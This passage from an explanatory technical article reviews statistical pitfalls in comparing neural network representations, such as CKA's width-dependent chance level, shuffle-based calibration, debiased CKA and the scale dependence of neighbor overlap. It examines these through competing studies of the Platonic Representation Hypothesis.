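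A layer's width, meaning its number of neurons, limits its effective dimension but does not determine it. Random noise uses nearly all the available directions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compares a random table of 1,024 rows (inputs) and 1,024 columns (neurons) with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. An approximation cited in the paper implies that CKA rises from about 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. If both tables have far more columns than inputs, CKA approaches 1.

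Representations in trained networks vary along far fewer directions than noise does. Shi and colleagues found that the highest effective dimension of any layer was 92 in the smallest Pythia language model and 261 in OpenLLaMA 13B, which has several thousand neurons per layer. In the OpenLLaMA family, this maximum rose with model size, from 202 at 3 billion parameters to 229 at 7 billion and 261 at 13 billion, and the chance level of CKA rose with it.

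Gröger and colleagues call this the width confounder. They tested it on two families of vision models whose members differ only in width, using the same 1,024 images throughout. The score needed to beat chance rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88).

Width also inflates CKA between related models. Suppose two models each have 1,024 equally strong directions and share enough signal that their CKA on unlimited data would be 0.25. On 1,024 inputs, their measured CKA is about 0.62, while two unrelated models of this kind would score 0.50. The measured value is about a quarter of the way from the chance level of 0.50 to 1, which matches the true CKA of 0.25.

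The mistake is easy to make with brain recordings, which have few inputs and many measurements. Murphy and colleagues used CKA to compare two image networks with recordings of people looking at photographs. The scores were high enough to look like good matches for both fMRI scans and MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields. Shuffling the rows of the brain data lowered CKA only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG, so the fMRI scans showed a little real agreement with the networks and the MEG recordings showed none.

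### Searching for the best pair of layers

The search for the best pair of layers in the original study raises the chance level further. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum for unrelated models is at most

$$\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where μ is the chance level of each layer pair, σ measures how much the scores vary around it, and M is the number of pairs. The bound holds even when neighboring layers are nearly identical, though in that case the real increase is smaller.

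Picking the best-scoring pair of layers raises the chance level for neighbor overlap only slightly. If chance scores typically deviate by 0.001 from their average of 0.0098, the best of 1,000 independent layer pairs would score about 0.013 by chance. The overlap of 0.16 in the original study is still about twelve times that.

To see the effect on CKA, Gröger and colleagues built pairs of artificial models from unrelated random layers of equal width and varied the number of layers from 2 to 128. The highest CKA between a layer of one model and a layer of the other rose with depth.

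The number of layer pairs seems to matter much less in trained networks. For 136 pairs of language and vision models, Shi and colleagues shuffled the inputs and compared the highest CKA of any layer pair, averaged across shuffles, with the highest average CKA of any single layer pair. The difference was only 0.00006. Layers of a real network have different effective dimensions, so one layer pair can have a much higher chance level than the others and give the highest CKA in nearly every shuffle. The chance level of the maximum is then almost exactly that pair's chance level.

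### Calibrating a score by re-pairing

Gröger and colleagues propose estimating the chance level directly, without a formula. For two models with many layers, the procedure works as follows.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle for all of its layers. Compute every layer pair again and keep the highest score.
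3. Repeat the second step 200 to 500 times with new shuffles.
4. Put the observed score and all the shuffled scores in one list, sort it, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
5. Rescale the observed score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and the maximum stays 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose the highest CKA between two models is 0.40, and the 476th smallest of the 501 scores in the list after 500 shuffles is 0.20. The calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.25. If no shuffled score reaches 0.40, the p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles.

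Suppose a larger language model has a CKA of 0.42 with the same vision model, but its threshold is 0.26. Its calibrated score is 0.22, so it scores higher than the smaller model before calibration but lower afterwards. Calibration hardly changes neighbor overlap. An overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013 becomes 0.149.

Calibrating each layer pair separately and then picking the highest result would inflate the score again, as Gröger and colleagues confirmed with their artificial models, so the search has to be repeated inside every shuffle. Unrelated models then get a calibrated score above 0 at most 5% of the time. The procedure works for any score with a known maximum, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* applies it to all of its measures, including spanning trees.

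The guarantee holds only if each input could equally well have been paired with any other. If the evaluation set contains ten frames from each of a hundred videos, the frames of one video resemble each other in both models, and shuffling all the frames freely gives too low a threshold. The shuffles have to be restricted to preserve this grouping, for example by moving each video's frames together.

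Shuffling also cannot separate learned agreement from the similarity already present in the inputs, which Cui and colleagues found to be a problem for CKA. Re-pairing destroys both, so both count as agreement above chance. In one simulation by Gröger and colleagues, unrelated random networks given the same inputs had a calibrated CKA of 0. But those inputs were random numbers, which don't resemble one another as photographs do, so an untrained network is still a necessary control.

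### Debiased CKA

For CKA, a shortcut is to use debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues added in an update to their paper. The chance level comes from each input's inner product with itself, so debiased CKA leaves out the diagonals of the Gram matrices and adjusts the centring to match. Its chance level is exactly 0 at every layer, whatever the effective dimension. Shi and colleagues give its typical deviation from 0 under shuffling, which is only 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs.

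In the brain comparison by Murphy and colleagues, debiased CKA was 0 for both random and shuffled data, as it should be. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports debiased CKA as the main score because ordinary CKA can be high for unrelated representations, and uses neighbor overlap only as a supporting check.

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) addresses an error in the opposite direction. An electrode array records only a few of the neurons in a brain area, which makes the usual versions of CKA underestimate similarity, even when they are corrected for the number of inputs. The paper's estimator corrects for limited samples of both inputs and neurons. Missing neurons are rarely a problem for language and vision models, since one can read out every neuron in a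 layer.

Gröger and colleagues compared their procedure with both corrections on artificial data. Calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, with and without a real signal. The estimator from Chun and colleagues stayed near its maximum whenever there was a signal, probably because the test data had no missing neurons, which the estimator is meant to correct for. Debiased CKA is therefore enough for comparing one pair of layers with linear CKA, and shuffling is needed only to get a p-value. Calibration is more useful for scores that have no debiased version, such as neighbor overlap.

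### The reanalysis of 204 pairs

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' language-vision experiment with calibrated scores, using the 204 pairs formed by 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each score, they measured how strongly the best value over all layers correlated with the language model's capability rank.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
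|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes score | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes correlations come from only 48 pairs, all with DINOv2 as the vision model, because each shuffle requires a new singular value decomposition and the full set would have taken too long.

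Scores that compare the whole geometry lost much of their trend, while scores that compare neighbors kept it. Replacing the rank with bits per byte did not change this pattern, nor did setting the threshold at 90% or 99% instead of 95%. The pattern also appeared with videos and their descriptions, where calibrated CKA showed no trend but neighbor overlap rose with the size of the video model.

They conclude that networks converge on local neighborhoods but not on a common global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and present it as a refinement of the Platonic version, which makes a stronger claim. They also argue that the models agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on how far apart the neighbors are.

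Global agreement remained after calibration. All 204 pairs still had significantly higher CKA than shuffled pairs, and most had the lowest possible p-value. CKA's relation to capability weakened, but a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, although Gröger and colleagues describe calibrated CKA as showing no systematic increase.

The 204 pairs also amount to fewer than 204 independent observations, because only 12 language models vary in capability and each appears in 17 pairs. The table leaves out RSA, which would have been informative because it compares all the distances and already has a chance level of 0.

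The result for debiased CKA is the strangest. Its chance level is 0 and random deviations from it are tiny, so even after a search over a thousand layer pairs, the threshold should be about 0.01 or less. Subtracting so little from every score should not turn a correlation of 0.65 into −0.01 unless the scores are very small. Shi and colleagues used the same estimator on a similar set of models and found almost no change, from 0.37 to 0.36. They could not explain why the two results differ.

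### Whether calibration removes a real trend

Shi and colleagues object mainly to calibrating the maximum score across layer pairs. The threshold for that maximum follows the highest chance level among all the pairs, but the pair with the highest chance level may not be the pair whose layers agree best. When the two differ, calibration subtracts one pair's chance level from another pair's score.

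Shi and colleagues tested BLOOMZ, a family of language models, in five sizes from 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters. The highest CKA with vision models was usually in the last tenth of the layers, but the highest chance level was usually in the first two, where the effective dimension rose from 134 in the smallest model to more than 240 in the three largest. From the smallest model to the largest, the highest CKA rose from 0.336 to 0.384 and the highest chance level rose from 0.135 to 0.184, so subtracting one from the other removed the trend. The chance level in the layers with the highest CKA was much lower, between 0.107 and 0.121, and subtracting that instead restored most of the trend.

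They measured the trend in four families as the rank correlation between model size and score, averaged over 17 vision models. The correlation is 1 if the score always rises with size and −1 if it always falls.

| Language models | Best layers: raw CKA | Best layers: calibrated CKA | Best layers: debiased CKA | Middle layers: calibrated CKA | Last layers: calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
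| BLOOMZ, 5 sizes | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1, 3 sizes | 0.68 | −0.85 | −0.38 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 sizes | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia, 7 sizes | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Calibrating the maximum CKA across layers removed the upward trend with model size in BLOOMZ, reversed it in LLaMA-1 and weakened it in OpenLLaMA. Calibration made little difference in Pythia, where raw CKA grew almost four times as fast as the threshold. At the middle and last layers, calibrated CKA rose with size in every family. Calibration barely changed neighbor overlap anywhere, as expected for a score whose chance level is the same for every layer and model. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

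Their explanation is convincing for BLOOMZ but less so for LLaMA-1. In LLaMA-1, the highest chance levels were in the same late part of the network as the best agreement. Between the 7-billion and 30-billion models, the threshold rose by 0.033 and the highest CKA by only 0.014. The trend was still −0.91 after subtracting the best-agreeing layers' own threshold. Debiased CKA, which has no chance level to subtract, also fell with size at the best layers. Much of the raw increase with size in LLaMA-1 therefore seems to have come from a rising chance level, as Gröger and colleagues would predict.

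The increase at LLaMA-1's middle layers looks real, since CKA there rose from 0.184 to 0.227 between the 7-billion and 13-billion models while the threshold rose only from 0.052 to 0.067. Larger LLaMA models may resemble vision models more at a typical depth even if their most similar layer is no closer than that of smaller models. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis does not specify whether similarity should increase at a typical layer or at the most similar one.

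Most of these trends are weak evidence, because each family has so few sizes. Three models can appear in only six orders, so a perfect trend has a one in six chance of arising by accident. No result for LLaMA-1 or OpenLLaMA can be statistically significant on its own, including the change from 0.68 to −0.85. Comparing each language model with 17 vision models doesn't solve this, since all 17 are compared with the same three language models. Depth and width also grow with size in both families, so we can't tell which of them causes the result.

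Pythia offers the best test, with seven models trained on the same text in the same order. Before downloading the models, Shi and colleagues predicted that calibration would lower the CKA trend by at least 0.10. It fell by only 0.03, so their main prediction failed and the trend remained after calibration. They can explain this after the fact, because raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. But the largest Pythia model they tested has only 6.9 billion parameters, so the result is only weak evidence about larger models.

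Shi and colleagues combined the BLOOMZ, LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA models and computed the same kind of correlation as in the reanalysis. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.50 to 0.40 for CKA and left it at 0.51 for neighbor overlap. The direction agrees with Gröger and colleagues, but the drop for CKA is about a quarter as large, and the uncertainty is wide enough that CKA might not have dropped more than neighbor overlap did. The sets of models also differ somewhat, and in particular Shi and colleagues' set lacks the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

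On balance, the width effect is real, so raw CKA should not serve as evidence of convergence across models of different sizes. The stronger claim that only neighborhoods converge goes beyond the evidence. Debiased CKA avoids the dispute about thresholds, and at the best layers it rose with model size in three of the four families.

### Preprocessing can reverse the trend

All the results in the table also depend on how the activations were preprocessed. Huh and colleagues capped the absolute value of each activation, keeping its sign, and then scaled each vector to length 1. They set each model's cap by taking the 95th percentile of the absolute activations for each input, across all layers, and averaging it over the inputs. Gröger and colleagues and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* followed the same procedure.

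Shi and colleagues tried only scaling the vectors, without the ceiling. They used the middle layers of BLOOMZ and subtracted the average shuffled score from each result, so there was no layer search or threshold.

| BLOOMZ, middle layers | With the ceiling | Without the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Trend of CKA with size | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| Trend of neighbor overlap with size | 0.84 | −0.92 |
| CKA above chance | 0.113 to 0.130 | 0.007 to 0.014 |
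| Neighbor overlap above chance | 0.034 to 0.041 | 0.018 to 0.024 |

Without the ceiling on large activations, CKA fell at every step up in size for all 17 vision models. Nothing else had changed, including the models and the inputs.

CKA above chance was roughly ten times higher with the ceiling on activations, as one would expect if a few neurons with huge activations dominated the language model's Gram matrix. Limiting these activations gives the other neurons more influence on the score. This is sensible if the huge activations have little to do with a caption's meaning, but it is still a choice about which parts of the representation to compare, and a next-token predictor may well use those activations.

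The choice affects the argument over calibration too. Without the ceiling, the trend of the highest CKA across the Pythia models fell from 0.68 to −0.06 after calibration, though this depended heavily on the largest model. Across the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA models, the trend was already negative before calibration. The finding that calibrated CKA keeps rising at fixed layers therefore holds for one way of preparing the data. The choice also affects neighbor overlap, whose trend at BLOOMZ's middle layers reversed even though its chance level never changes.

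These five sizes of one family show that calibration alone cannot make a trend trustworthy, though they are too few to show how common such reversals are. Anyone testing for convergence should choose the preprocessing and layers before seeing the scores, then check whether the trend remains without the ceiling.

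## Why neighbor overlap stays low while its trend rises

The values of k and n determine both the chance level of neighbor overlap and how fine a distinction the score tests. Ten neighbors are about 1% of the original evaluation set but less than a millionth of a set of 15 million. Two models can agree about which items are in the closest 1% and still disagree about which are in the closest millionth.

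### What counts as a neighbor among 1,024 captions

An input's nearest neighbor is the closest one in the dataset, which may not be very close. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a caption about a lighthouse on the Dutch island of Schiermonnikoog. Among the 1,024 Wikipedia captions, its ten nearest neighbors in a language model included a Welsh beach, a Swiss mountain and a street in Vienna. Among a million captions, they were other places on the island and lighthouses elsewhere. With the larger dataset, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbor rose from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA, and the average for images rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2.

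When there are few candidates, two models can share a neighbor because the set contains nothing closer. With more candidates, each model's nearest neighbor is closer, but the two models may no longer have the same one. For a caption about the rear of a 2004 Volvo S80, the nearest of the 1,024 captions described a Holden station wagon. In the set of a million, the nearest caption described the front of the same Volvo. DINOv2's nearest image was a different one, since a vision model may well match a car's pose before its make.

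Distances to neighbors shrink slowly as the number of inputs, n, grows. Shi and colleagues note that if the inputs locally fill a space of d dimensions, the distance to the kth neighbor is roughly proportional to (k/n)^(1/d). With ten dimensions, going from 1,024 inputs to 15 million brings the tenth neighbor only about 2.6 times closer.

### From 1,024 pairs to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues published their scaling experiment in April 2026 and later revised the paper. They kept the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for their neighbors in larger and larger pools of n pairs, up to a million from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web.

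Overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA at k = 10 fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When k was set to 1% of the number of pairs, or 150,000 neighbors in the largest pool, the overlap hardly changed.

They ruled out several simple explanations. Duplicates would have inflated the overlap, so they first removed near-identical images and repeated captions, which took out about 1.2 million of the 3.6 million Wikipedia pairs. The fall remained when they searched again for the best pair of layers at every pool size, and when they used larger models or models from other families. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 480 words raised the overlap, but it still fell. Text-video and text-audio pairs showed the same pattern in pools of up to 100,000.

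Any pair of models might lose overlap in a larger pool, so Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same modality on up to a million Wikipedia inputs. At k = 1, overlap stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. No same-modality pair lost more than about half of its overlap, while the vision-language pair lost about 98%.

These two pairs are easy comparisons, because each pairs models from the same family with the same kind of training. DINOv2 and CLIP are a fairer control. They shared fewer neighbors than the two DINOv2 models, but their overlap was also far more stable than the overlap between vision and language models.

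### The capability trend at two scales

The trend also depended on the pool size and k. On the 1,024 pairs, better language models had higher overlap with DINOv2, as in the original study. On a million pairs with k = 10, all the language models scored near 0 and the trend disappeared. With k = 10,000, or 1% of the pool, the trend returned and largely matched the original.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original trend reflects agreement about coarse groupings, such as ships, churches or maps, and not about fine detail. They apply the same explanation to the claim by Gröger and colleagues that models converge on local neighborhoods, because those neighborhoods contained between 1% and 10% of the inputs and so were not very local. On this view, the "local" agreement that survived calibration and the "global" agreement that weakened both reflect the same coarse overlap.

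The trend returns at 1%, which is good evidence for this reading. Its disappearance at k = 10 is weaker evidence, because a trend is hard to see when scores are near 0. If overlap doubled from 0.005 to 0.01 between the weakest and the strongest language model, the points would look almost flat on a plot scaled to fit scores of 0.16. Plotting the logarithm of the overlap would show whether any proportional increase remains.

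### The reply: a larger pool asks a stricter question

Shi and colleagues reply that the fall comes at least partly from a change of scale. With k fixed, a larger pool puts each input's nearest neighbors closer to it, so scores on 1,024 inputs and on 15 million measure agreement over different distances.

Their argument counts how many inputs model B moves across the boundary of an input's k nearest neighbors in model A. To do this, choose a cutoff on model B's distances such that the expected number of A's neighbors beyond it equals the expected number of other inputs within it. Call this number κ. If model B's distances from the input are independent of one another given model A's, then

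$$\text{expected share of neighbors lost}\approx\frac{\kappa}{k}$$

with an error of at most √(κ/2)/k. Only inputs near the boundary are likely to cross it, and the boundary moves inward as the pool grows.

Neighbor overlap can change greatly with the number of inputs, even when the relation between two models stays the same. Suppose that in model A the other inputs lie at evenly spaced distances between 0 and 100 from a given input, and that model B adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each distance. With 1,000 inputs, the ten nearest lie within a distance of 1, and the models share about 88% of them. With 100,000 inputs, the ten nearest lie within 0.01, much less than most of the amounts model B adds, and overlap drops to about 13%. If k, the number of neighbors compared, also rises from 10 to 1,000, overlap returns to about 88%.

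If model B instead multiplies each distance by a random factor between 1 and 2, short distances change by small amounts and long ones by large amounts, so overlap stays at about 0.9 however large the pool is. A larger pool lowers the overlap only when disagreement between the models shrinks more slowly than the distances do.

Shi and colleagues conjecture that pairs of models fall into three classes, depending on how overlap changes as n grows with k fixed. Overlap rises towards 1 if the models agree up to a local change of scale. It settles between 0 and 1 if they stretch the same smooth space differently. It falls to 0 if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. The derivation is heuristic, and they found no pair in the rising class in their experiments. Their rule for classifying slopes also labelled artificial examples of that class as flat, so this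 part of the conjecture remains untested.

### The COCO measurements

To see which pairs overlap less as the image set grows, Shi and colleagues measured overlap on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard image dataset. They compared 15 vision-language pairs, 10 pairs of vision models, and 4 pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in their random seed. All the representations came from middle layers.

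For vision-language pairs at k = 10, the median overlap fell from 0.091 on the smallest set to 0.0085 on the largest. The table gives the slope of log overlap against log n and the change in overlap it implies each time the set doubles in size.

| Pairs compared, k = 10 | Median slope | Loss of overlap when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia models from different seeds | −0.01 | under 1% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 14% |
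| A vision and a language model | −0.57 | 33% |
| Chance level | −1.00 | 50% |

Replacing the language models with sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, also lowered overlap for all 15 pairs.

Scores with the same ratio k/n were much more comparable. The medians for k = 100 were within 4% of those for k = 10 at the same ratio, though the medians for k = 1 differed by up to 19%. Overlaps from two studies are therefore best compared at the same k/n. An overlap of 0.16 with ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs is roughly comparable to one with 100 neighbors among 10,240, but not to one with ten neighbors among 10,240.

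### Testing both readings

Shi and colleagues are right that the scale changed. The two networks and their layers stay the same while the pool grows, so any fall in the score must come from a change in what it measures. Koepke and colleagues come close to agreeing in their revised paper. They note in the appendix that RSA and CKA stay flat as the pool grows, so the geometry the models share appears unchanged. The largest pool also came from the web instead of Wikipedia, which could account for some of the difference between 0.135 and 0.008.

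But a change of scale alone cannot explain why overlap falls for some pairs and not others. In the COCO experiment, every pair faced the same 64-fold increase in n. The Pythia pairs lost almost none of their overlap, while the vision-language pairs lost about 90%. So vision and language models disagree more about close inputs than about distant ones, relative to the distances involved. Koepke and colleagues were right about this disagreement, which became visible at the finer scale.

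Ranking model pairs by slope gives largely the same order as ranking them by overlap, so the slopes are less informative than they look. Identical models have an overlap of 1 and a slope of 0, unrelated models have a slope of −1, and pairs in between tend to have slopes in between. The theory also doesn't predict how steeply overlap should fall. When Shi and colleagues used measurements at 1,024 images to predict the slopes for vision-language pairs, the median prediction was −0.24, compared with an observed −0.57. Every version of their estimator had already failed a check on artificial data, so they did not run the formal test they had planned.

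Overlap can also be low but steady, evidently even between models of the same modality. For the vision pairs at k = 1, the median stopped falling at about 2,000 images and stayed between 0.082 and 0.088. The five vision models, which were trained in very different ways, are DINOv2, a masked autoencoder, an ImageNet classifier and two models that match images with captions. Their overlap is far below the 0.35 to 0.45 between two sizes of DINOv2, though the layers and images used also differ.

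When k = n/100, two unrelated models would have an overlap of about 0.01 at every n, so a stable overlap is not by itself evidence of agreement. The result of Koepke and colleagues is meaningful because the overlap is stable at more than ten times that value.

Koepke and colleagues' claim that the shared structure is only coarse is somewhat overstated. In the April version of their paper, they tested it on ImageNet, with one query image from each of the 1,000 classes and up to 49 other images per class in the pool. With all 49, DINOv2's nearest neighbor belonged to the query's class for 46.1% of queries and OpenLLaMA's for 58.0%, but the two models chose the same item for only about 11%. Koepke and colleagues took this as evidence that the models arrange the images within a class differently.

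Yet 11% is higher than we would expect if the models shared only the classes. If both always found the correct class and then picked one of its 49 images at random, they would pick the same image about 2% of the time. When the captions contained only the class name, agreement did fall to almost zero. With detailed captions, the models must therefore share some, but not most, of the structure within classes.

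### Several captions for one image

The original experiment also assumed that each image has exactly one caption, which is less plausible in larger pools. Koepke and colleagues tested this assumption with a dataset that has up to 12 generated images for each text prompt and up to 11 generated captions for each photograph. They added the extra images or captions one at a time and measured overlap at k = 10.

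Neighbor overlap fell from 0.119 to 0.012 with more images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 with more captions. But RSA stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 with more images and between 0.37 and 0.40 with more captions, and CKA was similarly stable.

The fall follows almost automatically from how the score works. Suppose a prompt has 12 images. Each image's ten nearest neighbors in the vision model will probably all come from the other 11. The prompt appears only once in the language model, so its ten nearest neighbors there must be other prompts. The two lists then have nothing in common, even if the models agree completely about which prompts resemble each other.

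In April, Koepke and colleagues left open whether the fall reflected real disagreement. In the revised paper, they call the fall a limitation of the protocol, because the overlap depends on both how many valid matches each input has and how the models arrange them. They also tried a version of the score that takes every input within a fixed distance and counts all captions or images from one source as a single item, and this version remained stable.

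The problem also occurs outside generated data. In the English Wikipedia set, 24.6% of images have more than one caption and 7.1% of captions belong to more than one image. Overlap fell there too as the number of captions per image, or images per caption, rose from one to five.

This complicates the scaling experiment because removing repeated captions and near-identical images still leaves many different photographs of the same bridge, with differently worded captions. A pool of 15 million contains far more of these than a set of 1,024. If photographs of one bridge cluster more tightly in the vision model than their captions do in the language model, overlap at k = 10 falls for much the same reason as in the experiment with 12 images per prompt. Nobody has measured how much of the fall this explains.

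### Whether newer models continue the trend

The original trend could still indicate convergence if overlap kept rising as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this on the original 1,024 pairs with 55 language models. They fitted a line to 19 models from the original study to predict a model's overlap with DINOv2 from its benchmark score. They then used that line to predict the overlap of 36 newer models, including Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS from 2025.

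R² measures the quality of the predictions. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the newer models' average overlap every time. A negative value means the line did worse than that guess. At −1.75, its squared error was 2.75 times the guess's. The last column comes from a separate check on 25 recent models without instruction tuning or other further training.

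| Benchmark | R² on the 19 original models | R² on 36 newer models | R² on 25 recent base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting Wikipedia text) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 |

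The trend partly continues on Wikitext and HellaSwag, the benchmarks closest to what language models learn by predicting text. On the other four, newer models score much higher than the original ones but have no more overlap with DINOv2. The last column shows that further training is not the cause, since recent base models also depart from the trend line. R² for these base models is negative on all six benchmarks, so even the partial continuation looks unreliable.

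The original line does seem to predict the newer models' overlap poorly, but this does not show that overlap has fallen. If the newer models all have similar overlap, their average predicts each one very well, and almost any sloping line will do worse. The line was also poorly determined on three of the reasoning and knowledge tests, where it explained less than half of the variation even among the models used to fit it. The size of the failure also depends on the analysis. The April version of the paper by Koepke and colleagues reported average values between −8.6 and −3.7 for the same four tests, much worse than the −1.75 to −0.58 in the revision.

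Neighbor overlap did not cause the plateau. In the revised paper, calibrated RSA and CKA gave a negative R² for the newer models on all six benchmarks. The CKA result means little because the original models showed almost no trend under CKA. Under RSA, the original models showed a substantial trend, with an R² of 0.69 on Wikitext, and the newer models did not follow it.

The most important limitation is that the vision model did not improve along with the language models. The plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but all four had the same kind of training. A fixed vision model could limit the overlap no matter how good the language model becomes. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts convergence when both models improve, and Koepke and colleagues leave that test to future work.

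### What a low but rising score supports

Defenders of convergence can point out that even the lowest of these scores is far above chance. With ten neighbors drawn from a pool of 15 million, the overlap expected by chance is 0.00000067, so an overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times higher. Koepke and colleagues give a factor of about 800, which is the factor for a pool of one million.

Such a ratio is overwhelming evidence that the models are related, but it is a poor measure of how much they share. Chance overlap is inversely proportional to the pool size n, so the ratio grows with the pool unless the measured overlap falls just as fast. In the COCO experiment, the median vision-language overlap rose from 2.3 to 14 times chance, even though the overlap itself fell by a factor of ten. Two identical models would score 1.5 million times chance on the pool of 15 million.

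Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations agree at every scale, so a high ratio combined with an overlap of about 1% indicates partial, coarse agreement. This is a good answer to anyone who takes the ratio as proof of convergence, but coarse agreement alone would produce a much lower overlap. If two models agreed perfectly on each input's nearest 150,000 neighbors but ordered them at random, their overlap at k = 10 would be about 0.00007, less than a hundredth of what Koepke and colleagues measured. Leftover duplicates may account for much of the difference, since most of the nearest-neighbor matches they inspected in the largest pools were near-duplicates. Some finer agreement probably remains, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

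In the original study, language models that predicted text better also shared more of each image's nearest neighbors with vision models, where the neighbors were the closest 1% of a small, varied set of inputs. This trend doesn't show where overlap will stop rising. It could climb steadily from 0.05 to 0.16 and then level off at 0.2, and results from newer models suggest that something like this may be happening.

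A low score shows that two models represent the world differently only if pairs that ought to agree score much higher with the same inputs and the same k/n. Shi and colleagues suggest measuring overlap at several values of k/n to find out what kind of agreement is increasing. If larger models gain overlap only when k/n is 1% or more, they are converging on broad groupings. If they also gain overlap at 0.01%, they are starting to agree on fine detail.

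## Whether models that share neighbors also share distances

Neighbor overlap counts a neighbor as shared even if the two models place it at very different distances. Gröger and colleagues tested distances separately, using CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which depends mostly on short distances. At a width of σ = 0.1, the scores of vision and language models fell to about 0 after calibration. They concluded that the models agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are.

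This result is weaker than it looks, because such a narrow kernel gives even nearest neighbors a similarity of almost 0. Koepke and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.50 between a Wikipedia caption and its nearest neighbor in OpenLLaMA. For vectors of length 1, that means a squared distance of 1 and a kernel value of e⁻⁵⁰. For an image and its nearest neighbor in DINOv2, the cosine similarity is 0.80 and the kernel value is e⁻²⁰. The exact values vary between layers, but if most are this small, the kernel leaves almost no information about distances to compare.

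At σ = 0.5, the same two pairs get similarities of 0.14 and 0.45, so the distances between neighbors do affect the score. At this width, Gröger and colleagues found agreement above chance, which rose with language model size at first, then levelled off and fell slightly for the largest models. At σ = 2 and σ = 5, agreement was also significant but changed little with model size. These results are evidence that agreement on distances stops growing with capability, but they give little reason to think the models have no local distances in common.

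### Which inputs are linked, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects to the comparison between neighbor overlap and CKA, because the two scores differ in two ways at once. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If only neighbor overlap keeps its trend after calibration, either difference could be the reason. The paper separates them with four scores:

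| | Which inputs are linked | Which inputs are linked, and at what distance |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Neighbor overlap | Neighbor overlap, weighted by agreement in length |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted by agreement in length |

A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. One can build it by going through the pairs from closest to farthest and linking each pair whose inputs are not yet connected, directly or through others. Suppose model A places five photographs on a line, with the dog at 0, the wolf at 1, the cat at 3, the truck at 10 and the bus at 11.5. Model B places the cat at 0, the dog at 2 and the wolf at 3, with the truck and bus at the same positions as in model A.

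| Link added | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog–wolf (length 1) | dog–wolf (length 1) |
| 2 | truck–bus (1.5) | truck–bus (1.5) |
| 3 | wolf–cat (2) | dog–cat (2) |
| 4 | cat–truck (7) | wolf–truck (7) |

After the third link, the next closest pair in model A is the dog and the cat, but they are already connected through the wolf, so the procedure skips them. The trees share two of their four links, so the spanning-tree overlap is 0.5. Neighbor overlap at k = 1 is 0.8, because only the cat's nearest neighbor differs between the models.

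The tree is global in the sense that it must connect every input. Each tree therefore has a link between the animals and the vehicles, while no neighbor link crosses that gap with k = 1. Most links in a tree can still be short. A tree on n inputs has n − 1 links, and two trees with randomly paired inputs share a fraction 2/n of them on average, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

The experiment used the same 204 pairs of vision and language models and the same calibration as the reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues. Spanning-tree overlap was significantly above chance for every pair and generally rose with the size of both models. Its rank correlation with neighbor overlap across the pairs was 0.968. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* concludes that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods to the links that connect the whole set.

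### Requiring the lengths to match

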